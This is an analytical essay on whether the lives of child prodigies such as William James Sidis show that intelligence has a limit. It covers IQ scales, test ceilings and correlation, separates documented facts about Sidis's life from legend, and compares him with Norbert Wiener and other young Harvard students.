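# What the lives of child prodigies show about the limits of intelligence

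## The question and the terms it needs

A child prodigy is a child who performs at the level of a trained adult in a demanding field, by convention before the age of about 10 to 12. William James Sidis (1898–1944) is the standard American example. On January 5, 1910, aged 11 and in his first year at Harvard, he lectured to the university's mathematical club on four-dimensional bodies. Montour (1977), in *William James Sidis, The Broken Twig*, puts the audience at more than 75 men, including professors. Fourteen years later a New York reporter found him working an adding machine for $23 a week. A New Zealand newspaper, the Hauraki Plains Gazette, carried the news in *Child Prodigy* (1924) under the heading "A clerk at 25". Sidis was still obscure when he died at 46.

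Many people take lives like this one as evidence about intelligence itself. Their argument has four steps:

1. Prodigies such as Sidis were far more intelligent than other people.
2. They did not achieve far more than other people.
3. So beyond a certain point, extra intelligence adds little to achievement.
4. So intelligence has a ceiling.

An early form of the question dates from the discovery of the clerk. *Apologia Pro Sua Vita*, a Harvard Crimson editorial of January 1924, paraphrases the reporter as concluding that precocity is "a flash in the pan". The student who wrote the editorial was not convinced. He argued that a small salary may not mean failure, since captains of industry like to boast that they were still sorting mail at twenty. He thought that entering college early and taking a degree at 16 showed a receptive mind that somebody had trained hard and narrowly, which is not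 the same as genius. He added that other prodigies, such as Mozart and Macaulay, had done well.

He also mentioned, half in mockery, University of Michigan figures showing that members of Phi Beta Kappa, the honour society for top students, earned less ten years after college than the average graduate. This is better evidence than the example of the clerk because it compares groups, but it is still weak, since pay at about 32 is a poor measure of what scholars achieve.

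The editorial's objections concern whether Sidis was so very intelligent, whether he really failed, and whether he is typical. They don't address the last step of the argument, which is the worst of the four. Even if extra intelligence stops helping at some level, it would not follow that nobody can have more of it. Extra height may stop helping basketball players past a certain point, but people can still be taller than that.

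Montour used the term "Sidis fallacy" for a related belief, that talent like Sidis's rarely matures or becomes productive. She thought this belief made schools refuse acceleration, which means letting pupils progress through school or university faster than their age group. One can reject the Sidis fallacy and still accept the argument above. If most prodigies became competent, productive professionals, one could still object that they had not achieved far more than other competent professionals.

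### Four claims in one word

"Ceiling", in the conclusion, can mean at least four different things.

The *threshold claim* is that above some level, often IQ 120, more intelligence adds nothing to achievement. The claim is about averages, so a single case, such as a brilliant clerk or a Nobel laureate, barely affects it. It would gain support if researchers followed a few thousand people with IQs above 120 and found that those at 150 published, invented and earned no more than those at 125. If these rates kept rising with IQ throughout that range, the claim would be wrong.

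The *surroundings claim* is that a person's circumstances, not their brain, set the limit on what they achieve. It is supported if children with equal scores get very different schooling, money or publicity and end up far apart, and weakened if children from the same homes and schools still end up roughly in the order of their early scores. If Sidis's parents and the newspapers stopped him, then his life does not show what a mind like his does when nobody stops it, and he is no longer an example of extra intelligence failing to help.

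The *human limit claim* is that the most able people are close to the highest mental ability that human biology allows. Jobs and prizes are only indirect evidence about this. Better evidence would come from a hard mental task with no maximum score. The claim would gain support if the best performance stopped improving even as more people took up the task. Steady improvement as the pool grew would be evidence against it, provided better training could not explain the gain. Finding that the most able people carry only a modest share of the gene variants that raise ability would also be evidence against it.

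The *general limit claim* is that no mind of any kind could be much more intelligent than the ablest people. An argument from physics or the theory of computation might support it by showing that no reasoner could solve the problems that the ablest people can't. A single nonhuman mind that outdid the ablest people across most intellectual work would refute it. Biographies of human beings can't provide either such an argument or such a counterexample.

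If the general limit claim is true, so is the human limit claim, because people are one kind of mind. The human limit claim could still be true without the general one. Sprinters may be close to what muscle and bone allow, but we can't infer from that how fast a car can go. The threshold claim could be true even if intelligence had no limit at all.

### What an IQ score states

The first step of the argument requires a measure of intelligence, which in practice is IQ. The term "IQ" has referred to two quite different scales.

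On a hypothetical test, ten-year-olds average 60 points. The *standard deviation* is the usual measure of how widely their scores scatter around that average. Calculating it means squaring each child's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. If the standard deviation is 10 points and the scores follow the bell curve (the normal distribution), about two thirds of the children score within one standard deviation of the average, between 50 and 70, and about 95 percent score within two, between 40 and 80.

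A *deviation IQ*, the modern kind, restates a child's position on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A ten-year-old girl who scores 80 on the invented test is 20 points, or two standard deviations, above the average for her age group, so her IQ is 100 + 2 × 15 = 130. This ranks her above about 98 in every 100 children her age.

A *ratio IQ*, the older kind of IQ, is a child's mental age divided by their actual age, times 100. Mental age is the age at which the average child performs as well as this child does. A five-year-old boy who performs as well as the average ten-year-old has a ratio IQ of 10 ÷ 5 × 100 = 200. The score measures how advanced he is for his age, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed rank among children his age.

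Montour describes V., a seven-year-old girl with an IQ of 212, and places that score seven standard deviations above the mean. As a rank on the bell curve, that would be about one person in 780 billion, several times the number of people who have ever lived. The score makes good sense as a ratio of mental age to actual age, since a mental age of nearly 15 at the age of seven gives 212. V. had mastered her school subjects at ninth-grade level, which is typical of pupils aged 14 or 15.

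Ratio scores do not work for adults, because performance on these tests stops rising with age. A 40-year-old with a ratio IQ of 200 would have to match the average 80-year-old, who does no better than the average 40-year-old.

### Rarity, and scores above 160

The bell curve gives an expected frequency for every deviation IQ. The last column of the table applies those frequencies to a group of 2,200 children, the size of the norm sample for the current Wechsler test for children, the WISC–V. Children in a norm sample take the test first, and their results are used to convert later children's answers into IQs.

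| Deviation IQ | Standard deviations above average | Expected frequency at or above this score | Expected number among 2,200 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 50 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 3 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.07 |
| 170 | 4.67 | 1 in 650,000 | 0.003 |

So a norm sample of ordinary size will very probably contain nobody at 160. In *Extended Norms*, a technical report from the test's publisher, Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019) found that only 16 of the 2,200 children had any composite score of 150 or more, even though the test yields over a dozen composites for each child. Such a sample is too small to check whether one child in 32,000 really reaches 160, as the curve predicts. Random error is also larger at the top of the scale, as Lewis Terman, who built the best-known American test of the ratio era, pointed out in 1937.

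The second problem is the *test ceiling*, the level above which a test no longer separates people because they all get nearly everything right. Scores on each WISC–V subtest normally stop at 19. In the Block Design subtest, children copy patterns with coloured blocks. Raw scores go up to 58, but a child who has just turned six needs only 39 to get a 19. Two children of that age with raw scores of 40 and 57 therefore both get 19.

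Raiford and colleagues extended the subtests to 28 points and the composites to 210. On the longer scale the child with 40 stays at 19 and the child with 57 gets 28. Older children gain less, because by about age ten they are near the end of the questions when they reach 19. The team then rescored 108 highly gifted children. The average full-scale IQ rose from 134.9 to 136.3 and the highest from 156 to 162, a real but small improvement. The highest score was still 48 points below the new maximum, even though psychologists had picked these children for being exceptional. The report puts a score of 180 at one child in 20 million.

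Warne (2026), in *Who Was William James Sidis?*, writes that no standardized test measures IQs above roughly 160. He is chief scientist at a company that sells an IQ test. The extended norms do go higher, so his claim isn't literally true, but it seems about right in substance.

The IQ of 250 to 300 that popular accounts give Sidis comes from family hearsay, not a test, according to Warne. The number would be meaningless even if it had a better source. A deviation IQ of 250 is ten standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, about one person in 10<sup>23</sup> would score that high, and 10<sup>23</sup> is more than ten trillion times the world's present population. The figure makes no more sense on the old ratio scale, because Sidis supposedly took the test as an adult, and a ratio IQ of 250 at age 40 means a mental age of 100. A columnist in Harvard Magazine's *The College Pump* called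 his IQ "stratospheric" without giving a number.

### Correlation

The second and third steps of the argument are about how intelligence and achievement go together, which is usually measured by a *correlation*, a number between −1 and 1. At 1, a person's score on one measure is enough to work out their score on the other exactly. At 0, the two scores have no straight-line relationship. A negative correlation means that high scores on one tend to go with low scores on the other.

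A correlation between 0 and 1 shows how much of an advantage carries over on average. If IQ and some measure of achievement both follow the bell curve and correlate at 0.5 (a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, not a finding), then on average half of an advantage in IQ carries over to achievement. People with an IQ of 130, which is two standard deviations above average, would average one standard deviation above the mean in achievement. But they would vary widely, and about one in eight would achieve less than the average person. In this example, each extra point of IQ raises average achievement by the same amount, however high the IQ, yet many clever people still lead undistinguished lives.

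A correlation does not show what causes what. Having rich parents, for example, might improve both test scores and careers. A test's ceiling, the highest score it can give, can also mislead. If 300 people get the top score, the score cannot correlate with anything among them, because it does not vary. Achievement would appear to rise with IQ only up to that level, and a careless reader might conclude that ability stops mattering there, when the test simply lacked questions hard enough to tell those 300 people apart.

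### Early, able, eminent

Sidis at 11 was *early*, but that doesn't establish that he was also one of the ablest mathematicians of his generation. The best testimony about his lecture comes from Norbert Wiener, a fellow prodigy who later founded cybernetics and was then a 15-year-old graduate student at Harvard. Wiener was careful in his praise. According to Montour, he judged that a first- or second-year graduate student of any age could have been proud of such a lecture. This is extraordinary praise for a child, but an adult who earned it would have made only a decent start, and universities produce such adults every year.

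Ratio IQ measures how far a child's mental development is ahead of his age, and that lead can shrink, as a lead in height can. A boy who is much taller than his classmates at 12 may become a very tall man, or he may just have started growing earlier. His height at 12 is evidence about his height at 25, but it isn't very strong evidence, and it gets stronger only once someone has measured many boys at both ages.

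*Eminence* means lasting public recognition for achievement, and researchers usually measure it by space in reference works or by major prizes. Ability helps a person become eminent, but so do a field in which results are visible, years of work, good health, luck, and a desire for recognition. Sidis apparently lacked that desire. The Hauraki Plains Gazette reported that he told his friends he wanted work that required no thinking, and he published one of his two books of the 1920s under a pseudonym. A man like that scores zero on a count of recognition, regardless of his ability.

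The argument's first step rests on how early these people developed, and its second on how eminent they became. Its conclusion is about ability, which neither of these measures. Connecting them requires knowing how often precocious children become able adults and how often able adults become eminent. Those rates can't be worked out from a single life.

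## William James Sidis: the record, the legend and the explanations

Much of what people repeat about Sidis comes from newspapers that misreported his age or relatives who exaggerated. Documents from his lifetime, such as a school register, his Harvard grades and a court opinion, settle some of the disagreements. Dan Mahony, an admirer who spent decades collecting this material, put much of it online. His *Failure?* lists press reports and documents by date, with his comments. It is useful for dates and grades, but Mahony is a poor judge of Sidis's achievements and gets the outcome of Sidis's lawsuit badly wrong.

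### The boy and his father's theory

Sidis was born on April 1, 1898, in New York according to Montour and in Boston according to most other accounts. His parents, Boris and Sarah, were Jewish emigrants from the Russian Empire, and both eventually earned medical degrees. Boris, a psychologist, had studied under William James at Harvard and named his son after him.

James believed that people normally stop work when they first feel tired, and that those who push on find energy they did not know they had, as a runner gets a second wind. The American Magazine (1910) opened a flattering article about the boy with this doctrine. Boris had turned it into a theory of education, in which a child trained from infancy would learn to draw easily on his "reserve energy". He was certain that this explained everything his son could do and, according to Montour, ruled out heredity.

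The teaching sounds mild. Boris spelled out words with alphabet blocks and pointed to the objects they named, and Sarah encouraged the boy to look things up for himself. The stories about the results vary widely in quality.

| Story | Where it comes from | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| He read the *New York Times* at 18 months | Harvard Magazine, long after his death | Legend. A family friend wrote in 1910 only that he could read before he was three |
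| He typed at four, and at five could find the weekday of any date | His father and the same friend | Family report |
| He passed a medical school anatomy examination | His father's remark that at six he *could* have passed one | Family report, improved in the retelling |
| He did seven grades of school in six months | The school register, which the Boston Transcript printed in 1906 | Recorded at the time, but the periods add up to about eight months |
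| He attended Tufts College before Harvard | The *New York Times* in 1909 and many later writers | Probably false. Sidis himself disputed it |

Harvard turned Sidis down twice because of his age, then admitted him as a special student in the autumn of 1909. The catalogue entry for Harvard University Archives' *William James Sidis personal archive* describes him as the college's youngest entrant, but Montour found that Paul Dudley, of the class of 1690, entered at ten. Mahony notes that Sidis took a single half-course in mathematics in his first year and got a B.

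### The lecture and the "breakdown"

The lecture of January 5, 1910 is well documented, although the reported attendance increased as the story was retold. Montour counts more than 75 people, including instructors, graduate students and guests. James Thurber's pseudonymous New Yorker profile, the most famous article about Sidis, gives a figure of about a hundred. Mahony, who published the club's minutes, thinks that only a few of the people in the audience were on the faculty.

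Sidis spoke about the regular figures of four-dimensional space, which are the counterparts of the cube and the other regular solids. One newspaper admired how easily he used the word "hectatonacosahedron", apparently the figure now called the 120-cell, which is bounded by 120 dodecahedra. The next morning the *New York Times* reported in a headline that he had put forward new theories.

Norbert Wiener, whose praise for Sidis's lecture is quoted in nearly every account of it, added that all the material was already available in the literature. His full passage, from his 1953 memoir, appears in an editor's note to the online text of Thurber's *Where Are They Now?* (1937). Montour quotes the passage without the remark about the literature and says the lecture rested on original theories. Wiener also wrote that he was convinced Sidis had not seen the existing sources, but her shortened quotation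 states this as fact.

If Wiener was right, Sidis at eleven worked out for himself part of a theory that the Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli had completed in the 1850s. That would be astonishing for a child, but it wasn't new mathematics, and nobody in the room could have known whether he would ever produce any. Daniel Comstock, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), still told reporters that Sidis would become a great mathematician.

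Three weeks later Sidis fell ill. On January 27 the *New York Times* reported in one item that he had influenza and in another that he had broken down from overwork. The next day it printed a rumour that he would never return to Harvard. The story reached New Zealand, where a newspaper item preserved in Papers Past, *Boy Prodigy's Collapse*, reported his father's answer that it was only influenza and remarked that Americans were saying "I told you so".

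In Thurber's version, the boy had a general breakdown soon after the lecture, and his family rushed him to his father's sanatorium in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. The sanatorium did not yet exist in January 1910. A benefactor had just given Boris the estate, and he planned to open in the spring. American Heritage's *William James Sidis* (1979) puts the breakdown a year later and states it as fact. According to Mahony, the Harvard transcript shows no interruption in the boy's studies.

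Abraham Sperling, a psychologist who interviewed Sidis's mother and his sister, Helena, for the 1946 book *Psychology for the Millions*, reported that both told him there had been no breakdown. The Sidis Archives, the website that Mahony founded, reproduce his chapter. The family's denial is weaker than it looks, because Helena was born in 1908 and was a toddler at the time of the supposed childhood breakdown. Wiener thought that Sidis did break down, but after his arrest in 1919. There is therefore good evidence that Sidis had influenza in 1910, but not that he had a breakdown in childhood. The evidence for a breakdown in adulthood is mostly Wiener's account.

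### Harvard, Houston and the arrest

Sidis graduated cum laude in June 1914, aged 16. Mahony gives his grades as 10 As, 9 Bs and 4 Cs. Sidis told reporters that the perfect life was one of seclusion and that he had always hated crowds.

Sidis taught mathematics at the Rice Institute in Houston before he went to law school. The Harvard Alumni Bulletin listed him as a fellow at Rice in October 1915, when he was 17. Most accounts, including Thurber's and Montour's, put law school first and have him arriving at Rice in 1918, aged 20. Montour thinks he failed there because he lacked the maturity for the job, and at 17, teaching students older than himself, he could hardly have had it. He left within a year, entered Harvard Law School in 1916, and left in 1919 in good standing but without a degree.

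Police arrested Sidis at a May Day demonstration in Boston's Roxbury district in 1919, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in jail for rioting and assault. Writers disagree about what happened next. Thurber says Sidis appealed and then vanished while on bail. Montour says he won his appeal. Mahony writes in one place that he served the time under house arrest with his parents.

Sidis wrote his own account around 1940, and the Sidis Archives quote him as saying that his parents had "kidnapped" him by arrangement with the district attorney. Mahony's list also records that the prosecutor dropped the case on April 25, 1923. Most likely, the appeal never came to trial and Sidis never went to prison, but his parents confined him for a long time and the charge remained pending for four years.

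### The clerk's books

The break with his parents was permanent. Boris died in October 1923 and Sidis stayed away from the funeral. In May 1924 he inherited $4,000, more than three years of his pay as a clerk. He published two books in the next two years.

*The Animate and the Inanimate* (1925) is Sidis's serious book. Its preface is dated January 1920, so he probably finished it at 21. It starts from a real puzzle. Most laws of physics work equally well in either direction of time, so a film of two billiard balls colliding looks just as plausible when run backwards. The second law of thermodynamics is an exception. Heat flows from hot things to cold ones, and a cup of tea never reheats itself from the air in the room.

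Sidis argued that the reverse of the second law of thermodynamics must be just as probable as the law itself. So he pictured the universe as an irregular three-dimensional checkerboard, with the law running forwards in half of the regions and backwards in the others. In the backward regions, stars would absorb light instead of giving it out, so we couldn't see them. He thought that living things also reverse the law on a small scale by drawing on a store of energy that lifeless matter cannot use, which is his father's idea of reserve energy applied to physics.

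The book does not predict black holes, although the inventor Buckminster Fuller, who had known Sidis at Harvard, read it in 1976 and wrote that it "clearly predicts the black hole". A black hole's gravity keeps light from escaping, whereas the dark stars in Sidis's theory absorb light because thermodynamics runs backwards there. Fuller was not a physicist, and he was pleased that Sidis had reached conclusions close to his own.

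Physicists had been arguing about the puzzle since the 1870s, and in the 1890s Ludwig Boltzmann had suggested that time might run the other way in distant parts of the universe. Physicists also have a better explanation of life than the book offers. Living things stay orderly by giving off heat and waste, so total disorder still increases. The book is good evidence that Sidis could sustain a difficult argument at 21, but it had no influence on physics.

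*Notes on the Collection of Transfers* (1926) is a book of about 300 pages on the slips of paper that let streetcar passengers change lines. Sidis owned more than 1,600 of them. He published the book under the name Frank Folupa, through a firm that charged authors to print their work. Thurber called it scholarly and laborious, which seems fair. American Heritage describes it as his only published work, but he had published another book in 1925.

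Sidis wrote *The Tribes and the States*, an unpublished 620-page history of North America, in the early or middle 1930s. Its main idea is that traditions belong to places, and each wave of newcomers picks up the customs of the people who lived there before. Sidis concluded that American democracy owes a great deal to Native American federations. He relied on the traditions of a Massachusetts tribe he called the Okamakammessets and on wampum belts, whose beadwork he treated as a form of writing.

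Those sources are difficult to check. According to the Sidis Archives, the tribe's name first appeared in print in the New Yorker's article about Sidis. The manuscript's admirers have included the novelist Robert Pirsig and a friend who thought it good enough for a textbook. Sperling showed two other manuscripts, on philology and anthropology, to a publisher, who found them "rather scholarly" and advised Helena to have specialists read them.

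Sidis also patented a perpetual calendar, edited several tiny periodicals and wrote 89 weekly columns about Boston history between 1941 and 1942. He kept doing intellectual work, but he published almost nothing through an editor or referee who was free to refuse it. One early paper appeared in a book by his father, and another in a psychology journal with a foreword by his father. His father's publisher also brought out *The Animate and the Inanimate*.

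Sidis died of a brain haemorrhage on July 17, 1944. Boston newspapers called him destitute, and Montour repeats this, but according to Mahony he had $652.81 in the bank. A friend, Shirley Smith, wrote to the Boston Traveler that he had been out of work for two weeks and was due to start a new job. She also objected to his portrayal as a recluse, saying he had many loyal friends, including her.

### The IQ of 250 to 300

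Sperling's 1946 chapter is the only source for this figure. Helena told him that a psychologist had tested her brother a few years before his death, that the score was the highest ever obtained, and that the psychologist put it between 250 and 300. Neither she nor Sperling named the psychologist, the test or the date. The number was therefore at least third-hand when Sperling published it, two years after Sidis died.

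Warne thinks the claim that Sidis had an IQ of 254 probably began with a civil service examination in New York in 1933, in which he came 254th on the hiring list. On this theory, someone in the family turned the rank into an IQ. This is a guess, but a good one, because the number matches and the family had a habit of exaggerating. Sidis mentioned the result in a letter at the time and called it "not so encouraging".

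Sidis's place of 254th on a list of civil service candidates is also weak evidence about his intelligence, but unlike the IQ figure of 250 to 300, it is an actual examination result from his adult life.

### The newspapers and the lawsuit

On January 7, 1910, two days after Sidis's lecture, the *New York Times* told its readers that child wonders usually fall into "mediocrity or something worse". The paper's editors thus expected him to decline fourteen years before they had the facts. After a reporter found him working as an adding-machine clerk in January 1924, an editorial headed "Precocity Doesn't Wear Well" declared that the fires which burned early had died down, although Sidis had written the manuscript of *The Animate and the Inanimate* four years earlier. According to Montour, the editorial also offered his example as a comfort to the parents of ordinary boys.

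Thurber's profile appeared in the New Yorker on August 14, 1937, with the subtitle "April Fool". Thurber worked from the notes of other reporters, including a young woman who had got into Sidis's rented room in Boston. The article describes Sidis's untidy bed and gasping laugh. It quotes him as saying that the sight of a mathematical formula made him physically ill, and says that a streetcar company gave him a pile of statistics and found him in tears an hour later.

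Twenty years later, Thurber said he had meant to curb the American habit of pushing talented children into the "glare of fame or notoriety". The article was an odd way to do that, because it brought national attention back to Sidis, who was 39 and hiding from reporters.

Sidis sued, claiming that the magazine had invaded his privacy under the laws of five states and had used his name for advertising or trade without his consent, which New York law forbade. He also claimed libel under the laws of nine other states. A trial judge dismissed the first two claims, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on July 22, 1940.

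Writing for the court in *Sidis v. F-R Pub. Corporation*, Judge Clark (1940) called the article "merciless in its dissection of intimate details" but ruled for the magazine. He reasoned that Sidis had been a public figure in 1910 and the public had expected great deeds from him, so whether he had fulfilled his early promise was "still a matter of public concern". On the New York claim, Clark held that a magazine reporting facts does not use a person's name for trade just because it sells copies. He left open whether some revelations might be so intimate and so unwarranted that public interest would not protect a publisher.

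Sidis asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In *Sidis v. F-R Publishing Corp* (1940), an order dated December 16, the Court refused and also denied him permission to proceed without paying its fees. The Court did not rule on the case, although Mahony describes a 5–4 decision in which Chief Justice Brandeis cast the deciding vote. Brandeis was never Chief Justice and had retired in 1939.

The libel claim remained because the magazine had not asked the judge to dismiss it. Sidis objected to the statements that he had attended Tufts and had skipped bail, among other things. The New Yorker settled the libel claim out of court, reportedly for $3,000. Sidis had lost the privacy claim, but Sperling and Shirley Smith both wrote that he had won, and Smith specified that he had won on privacy.

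### Montour's case for acceleration

Most academic discussion of Sidis still starts from Montour's 1977 paper in *American Psychologist*. She was less interested in why he failed than in the harm that the Sidis fallacy did to other gifted children. She argued that the saying "early ripe, early rot" was old but had lacked a famous example until Sidis.

She first tries to rule out the usual explanations. The evidence for a childhood breakdown was contradictory, and people recover from breakdowns anyway. Boris's teaching methods couldn't be the whole cause either, because the Berle family had used them on children who turned out well, including Adolf Berle, later an assistant secretary of state.

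Her own explanation is that Boris used the boy to advertise his theories, whereas Wiener's father, who held similar views, kept his son away from reporters. She also argues that both of Sidis's parents were cold, and quotes a 1976 letter from a relative, the critic Clifton Fadiman, who wrote that they could "educate a child but not rear him".

Montour concludes that exploitation and "emotional starvation", not acceleration, destroyed Sidis. She even suggests he needed more acceleration. Harvard made him wait two years, and he then took five years to finish his degree. With a faster start, he might have had a doctorate, and the safe academic post it could lead to, before his troubles began.

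Her paper has serious limits. She worked at Johns Hopkins University for the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, a programme that promoted acceleration, and she thanks its director for help with nearly every aspect of the paper. These ties gave her a reason to prefer any explanation in which early college was harmless, though they don't make her wrong.

The evidence that Sidis's parents were cold is essentially one letter, which Fadiman wrote 66 years after Sidis's lecture. Fadiman was five at the time of the lecture. He knew Sidis as an adult, when Sidis sometimes visited him, but he cannot have seen much of how the parents treated Sidis as a child.

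She also states motives as facts. She writes that it is "no wonder" that Sidis deliberately ruined his life to thwart his father. He may have felt that way, but she cites no letter or diary in which he says so, and most of his actions fit other motives equally well.

### Seven explanations

It seems very unlikely that study exhausted Sidis's mind. That explanation requires evidence that his abilities declined, but he finished a book at 21, his patents date from 1929 and 1930, and he wrote columns in the 1940s. Thurber's quotations, if accurate, are some evidence that he came to hate mathematics, but there is much less evidence that he couldn't do it. A co-worker quoted by American Heritage remembered him looking over tables that experts had prepared for some difficult statistical problems and suggesting a simple way round the difficulties.

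Forced teaching is harder to judge, because the effects of Boris's lessons can't be separated from the other effects of having him as a father. The Berle children are only weak evidence against it, because they had different parents and nobody made them famous. Lack of affection fits the missed funeral and the years of estrangement, but Sidis's parents had also locked him up when he was 21, which would have been reason enough to stay away even after a loving childhood.

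The evidence for publicity as an explanation is far better. Mahony lists 45 items about the father or the son in the *New York Times* alone between 1904 and 1944. Sidis repeatedly left jobs when colleagues found out who he was, and he sued a magazine for writing about him. He didn't always avoid attention, though. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Child Prodigies Who Became 20th-Century Celebrities* describes a gathering of famous prodigies that he attended in 1926, and the *New York Times* reported that he gave a speech.

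Fear of reporters explains Sidis's dull jobs and pseudonyms well, but not why he gave up mathematics in particular. He wrote history under a false name and could have written mathematics under one too.

His politics and the arrest explain the years from 1919 to 1923, when he faced a prison sentence and could not safely live in Massachusetts. He had left graduate study, Rice and law school before the arrest, so it can't have caused him to leave, though it may have kept him from going back.

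Sidis may also simply have wanted a quiet life. He said so at 16, before any of his later troubles. According to a letter in the Sidis Archives, his mother believed he chose jobs that paid enough to live on and left him free to think. Reporters quoted him as saying nearly the opposite, that he wanted work that needed no thought, but both accounts could be true if he preferred to do his thinking outside work.

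I would not call Sidis's seclusion an entirely free choice, and his friends didn't either. When he said as a boy that he wanted seclusion, he was partly reacting to four years of newspaper attention. He also kept looking for readers, and in the 1930s he offered a manuscript about Atlantis to a newspaper syndicate. He seems to have wanted people to read his work without becoming known himself.

The last and least dramatic explanation is that Sidis may have been extraordinary for his age but, as an adult, very able without being one of the great minds of his time. His grades fit this. More than half were below A, a superb record for a boy of 12 to 16 but an unremarkable one for a future great mathematician. His lecture also fits, since it covered known material at the level of a good graduate student, as does his book on physics.

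None of this is proof, because Sidis stopped doing mathematics too young for anyone to settle the question. Wiener, who knew him and could judge mathematicians far better than any reporter, believed that psychoanalytic help could have led him to a more useful and happier career. Wiener also remembered Sidis as a child well behind others his age in social development.

Publicity, followed by his arrest and confinement, seems to me the best explanation for why Sidis hid. It is a separate and still open question whether he produced no mathematics because he disliked the subject or because his talent as an adult was more ordinary.

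### Three uses of one life

Writers have used Sidis in three arguments, the oldest of which is about upbringing and heredity. Within days of the lecture, an article in The Nation, which Mahony thinks the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce may have written, held that native genius was plainly the larger part of the explanation. The Independent held that any boy with the same education could have done as well. His case can't settle the question, because his parents gave him both his genes and his lessons, and either theory would predict his success.

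The argument about acceleration has a similar problem. Sidis entered college early while he was front-page news and his father was using him to prove a theory, so nobody can separate the effect of early college from the effects of the other two. This problem applies both to the schools that used him as a warning and to Montour's suggestion that a quicker degree might have saved him.

The third use of his life is as evidence about intelligence and achievement, and here it shows something definite, that brilliance at 11 doesn't guarantee eminence at 40. We can't learn from it whether more intelligence brings more achievement, even in his own case. For that we would need a measure of his adult ability, and the only number anyone offers is Helena's. We would also need to know what he achieved when he tried, but by his early twenties he had stopped trying in mathematics, the one field where he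 had shown exceptional promise.

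## Other prodigies compared with Sidis

Sidis was one of several very young students at Harvard around 1910. The others are the closest comparison available, because they attended the same university and some had fathers with similar theories of education. In *Ex-Prodigy*, Wiener (1953) counts five boys, including Roger Sessions, who arrived a year after the rest.

| Student | Age at entry | Upbringing | Publicity as a boy | Adult life |
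|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Sidis | 11 | Mostly taught at home, with less than a year at school | Very heavy, for years | Clerk, died at 46 |
| Norbert Wiener | 14, as a graduate student | Taught by his father, then three years at high school | Heavy in 1909, lighter before | Mathematician, founder of cybernetics |
| Adolf Berle | 14 | Early lessons from his father, a clergyman | Some | Lawyer, adviser to President Roosevelt |
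| Roger Sessions | 14 | Wiener guessed that his family interfered less | Not known | Composer |
| Cedric Houghton | Between 11 and 15 | Not known | Not known | Died of appendicitis at about the time he expected to graduate |

Wiener once tried to unite the five prodigies in "a sort of prodigy club". He called the attempt ridiculous, because they had nothing in common except that their intelligence had developed early. He bowled with Berle a few times, became good friends with Houghton and barely knew Sessions.

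Berle had the most conventional career. According to the FDR Library, he earned his law degree at 21, the youngest man ever to do so at Harvard, and joined Louis Brandeis's firm, but Brandeis had earned his own Harvard law degree at a younger age. Seattle University School of Law's *About Adolf A. Berle* lists his later work on New Deal banking law and his term as ambassador to Brazil. While he was in office, *Time* described him as "a child prodigy who still likes to head the class".

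Three of the other four became eminent, and Houghton died too young to show whether he would have. This is an impressive record, but Wiener drew up his list some forty years later, when the famous names were the easiest to remember. A *New York Times* headline of January 1910 about "Harvard's Child Quartet," which Mahony reproduces, counted a girl among Sidis's three rivals, but she isn't among Wiener's five.

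### Wiener and Sidis

Newspapers compared William Sidis and Norbert Wiener from the start. In November 1909, The Sunday Oregonian remarked on the "strange similarity" of their cases, since both fathers came from Russia and had ties to Harvard, where Leo Wiener taught Slavic languages. Both men had begun teaching their sons very early, and they publicly credited the boys' achievements to their teaching methods rather than to talent. Both boys were also socially clumsy. Norbert asked his fellow students the time so often that they gave him a watch.

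Wiener's and Sidis's homes were less alike. Hulbert (2018), in *Excerpt from “Off the Charts”*, describes the Wieners' house as noisy and full of visitors, with plenty of neighbourhood friends for Norbert. The Sidis home was calmer, and Hulbert thinks neither parent noticed how isolated their son was. Wiener went to high school at about nine. A classics teacher there looked after him, and her nephew became his best friend. Sidis spent three months at high school and, according to Montour, his teachers were glad to see him go.

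Wiener entered Tufts, a smaller college near Boston, at almost 12 because his father wanted to spare him the attention he would get at Harvard. He lived at home and played with children his own age after classes. Sidis went to Harvard at 11, and Wiener remembered him living alone in a rooming house for most of the year. Hulbert writes that Sidis moved there later, after other students had bullied him out of a dormitory.

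Montour's contrast between a father who shielded his son and one who advertised him is too simple. Leo Wiener once kept his son Norbert from hearing William James's praise for one of Norbert's essays, in case it made him conceited. But Leo also explained his methods to journalists, and a photograph of Norbert circulated in the press in 1909. Leo tried to prevent conceit by saying, in company and in print, that his son was average and lazy. During algebra lessons he called him a fool and a donkey. Norbert wrote that his father's public statements made other professors hostile to him at Harvard.

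Wiener was not obviously the better mathematician when he and Sidis were young, and in 1911 Sidis probably looked more likely to become one. Wiener came to Harvard to study zoology and was very bad at laboratory work. The following year, at Cornell, he took a course on functions of a complex variable, a standard subject for a future mathematician, and found it too difficult. He had taken a class in postulate theory with Sidis and respected the younger boy's work.

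Wiener also struggled in early adulthood. He had been depressed since the summer of 1909, after Phi Beta Kappa turned him down at Tufts because its members doubted whether an infant prodigy's future would justify the honour. He took his doctorate at 18 and went to Cambridge to work with Bertrand Russell, who called his views a "horrible fog". At 21 he was drifting between jobs, some of which his father had found. His luck improved in 1918, when the army needed mathematicians to work on anti-aircraft fire. MIT, which cared little about his manners, then hired him.

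The journalist H. Addington Bruce, who wrote the flattering 1910 article about Sidis, knew both boys and Berle. His 1915 book *Psychology and parenthood* describes the three without naming them. One held a travelling fellowship, one was doing postgraduate work and the third was studying law. Bruce had watched one of them closely for more than eight years, and he thought all three were thriving. He was hardly neutral, since he was promoting their fathers' methods. Still, he was a family friend, and at the time he did not expect Sidis to turn out differently from the other two, although later writers found signs of failure throughout Sidis's childhood.

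Sidis and Wiener differed in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered. Montour singles out the exploitation of Sidis by his father, but the boys also differed in their schooling, their friends, their age on reaching Harvard, where they lived as students, and whether they finished a doctorate, were arrested or married. They may have differed in temperament and inborn talent too. Wiener had the better luck in nearly all of these, so nearly all of them could explain his greater success equally well. Some, such as the doctorate, may be early signs of success rather than causes of it.

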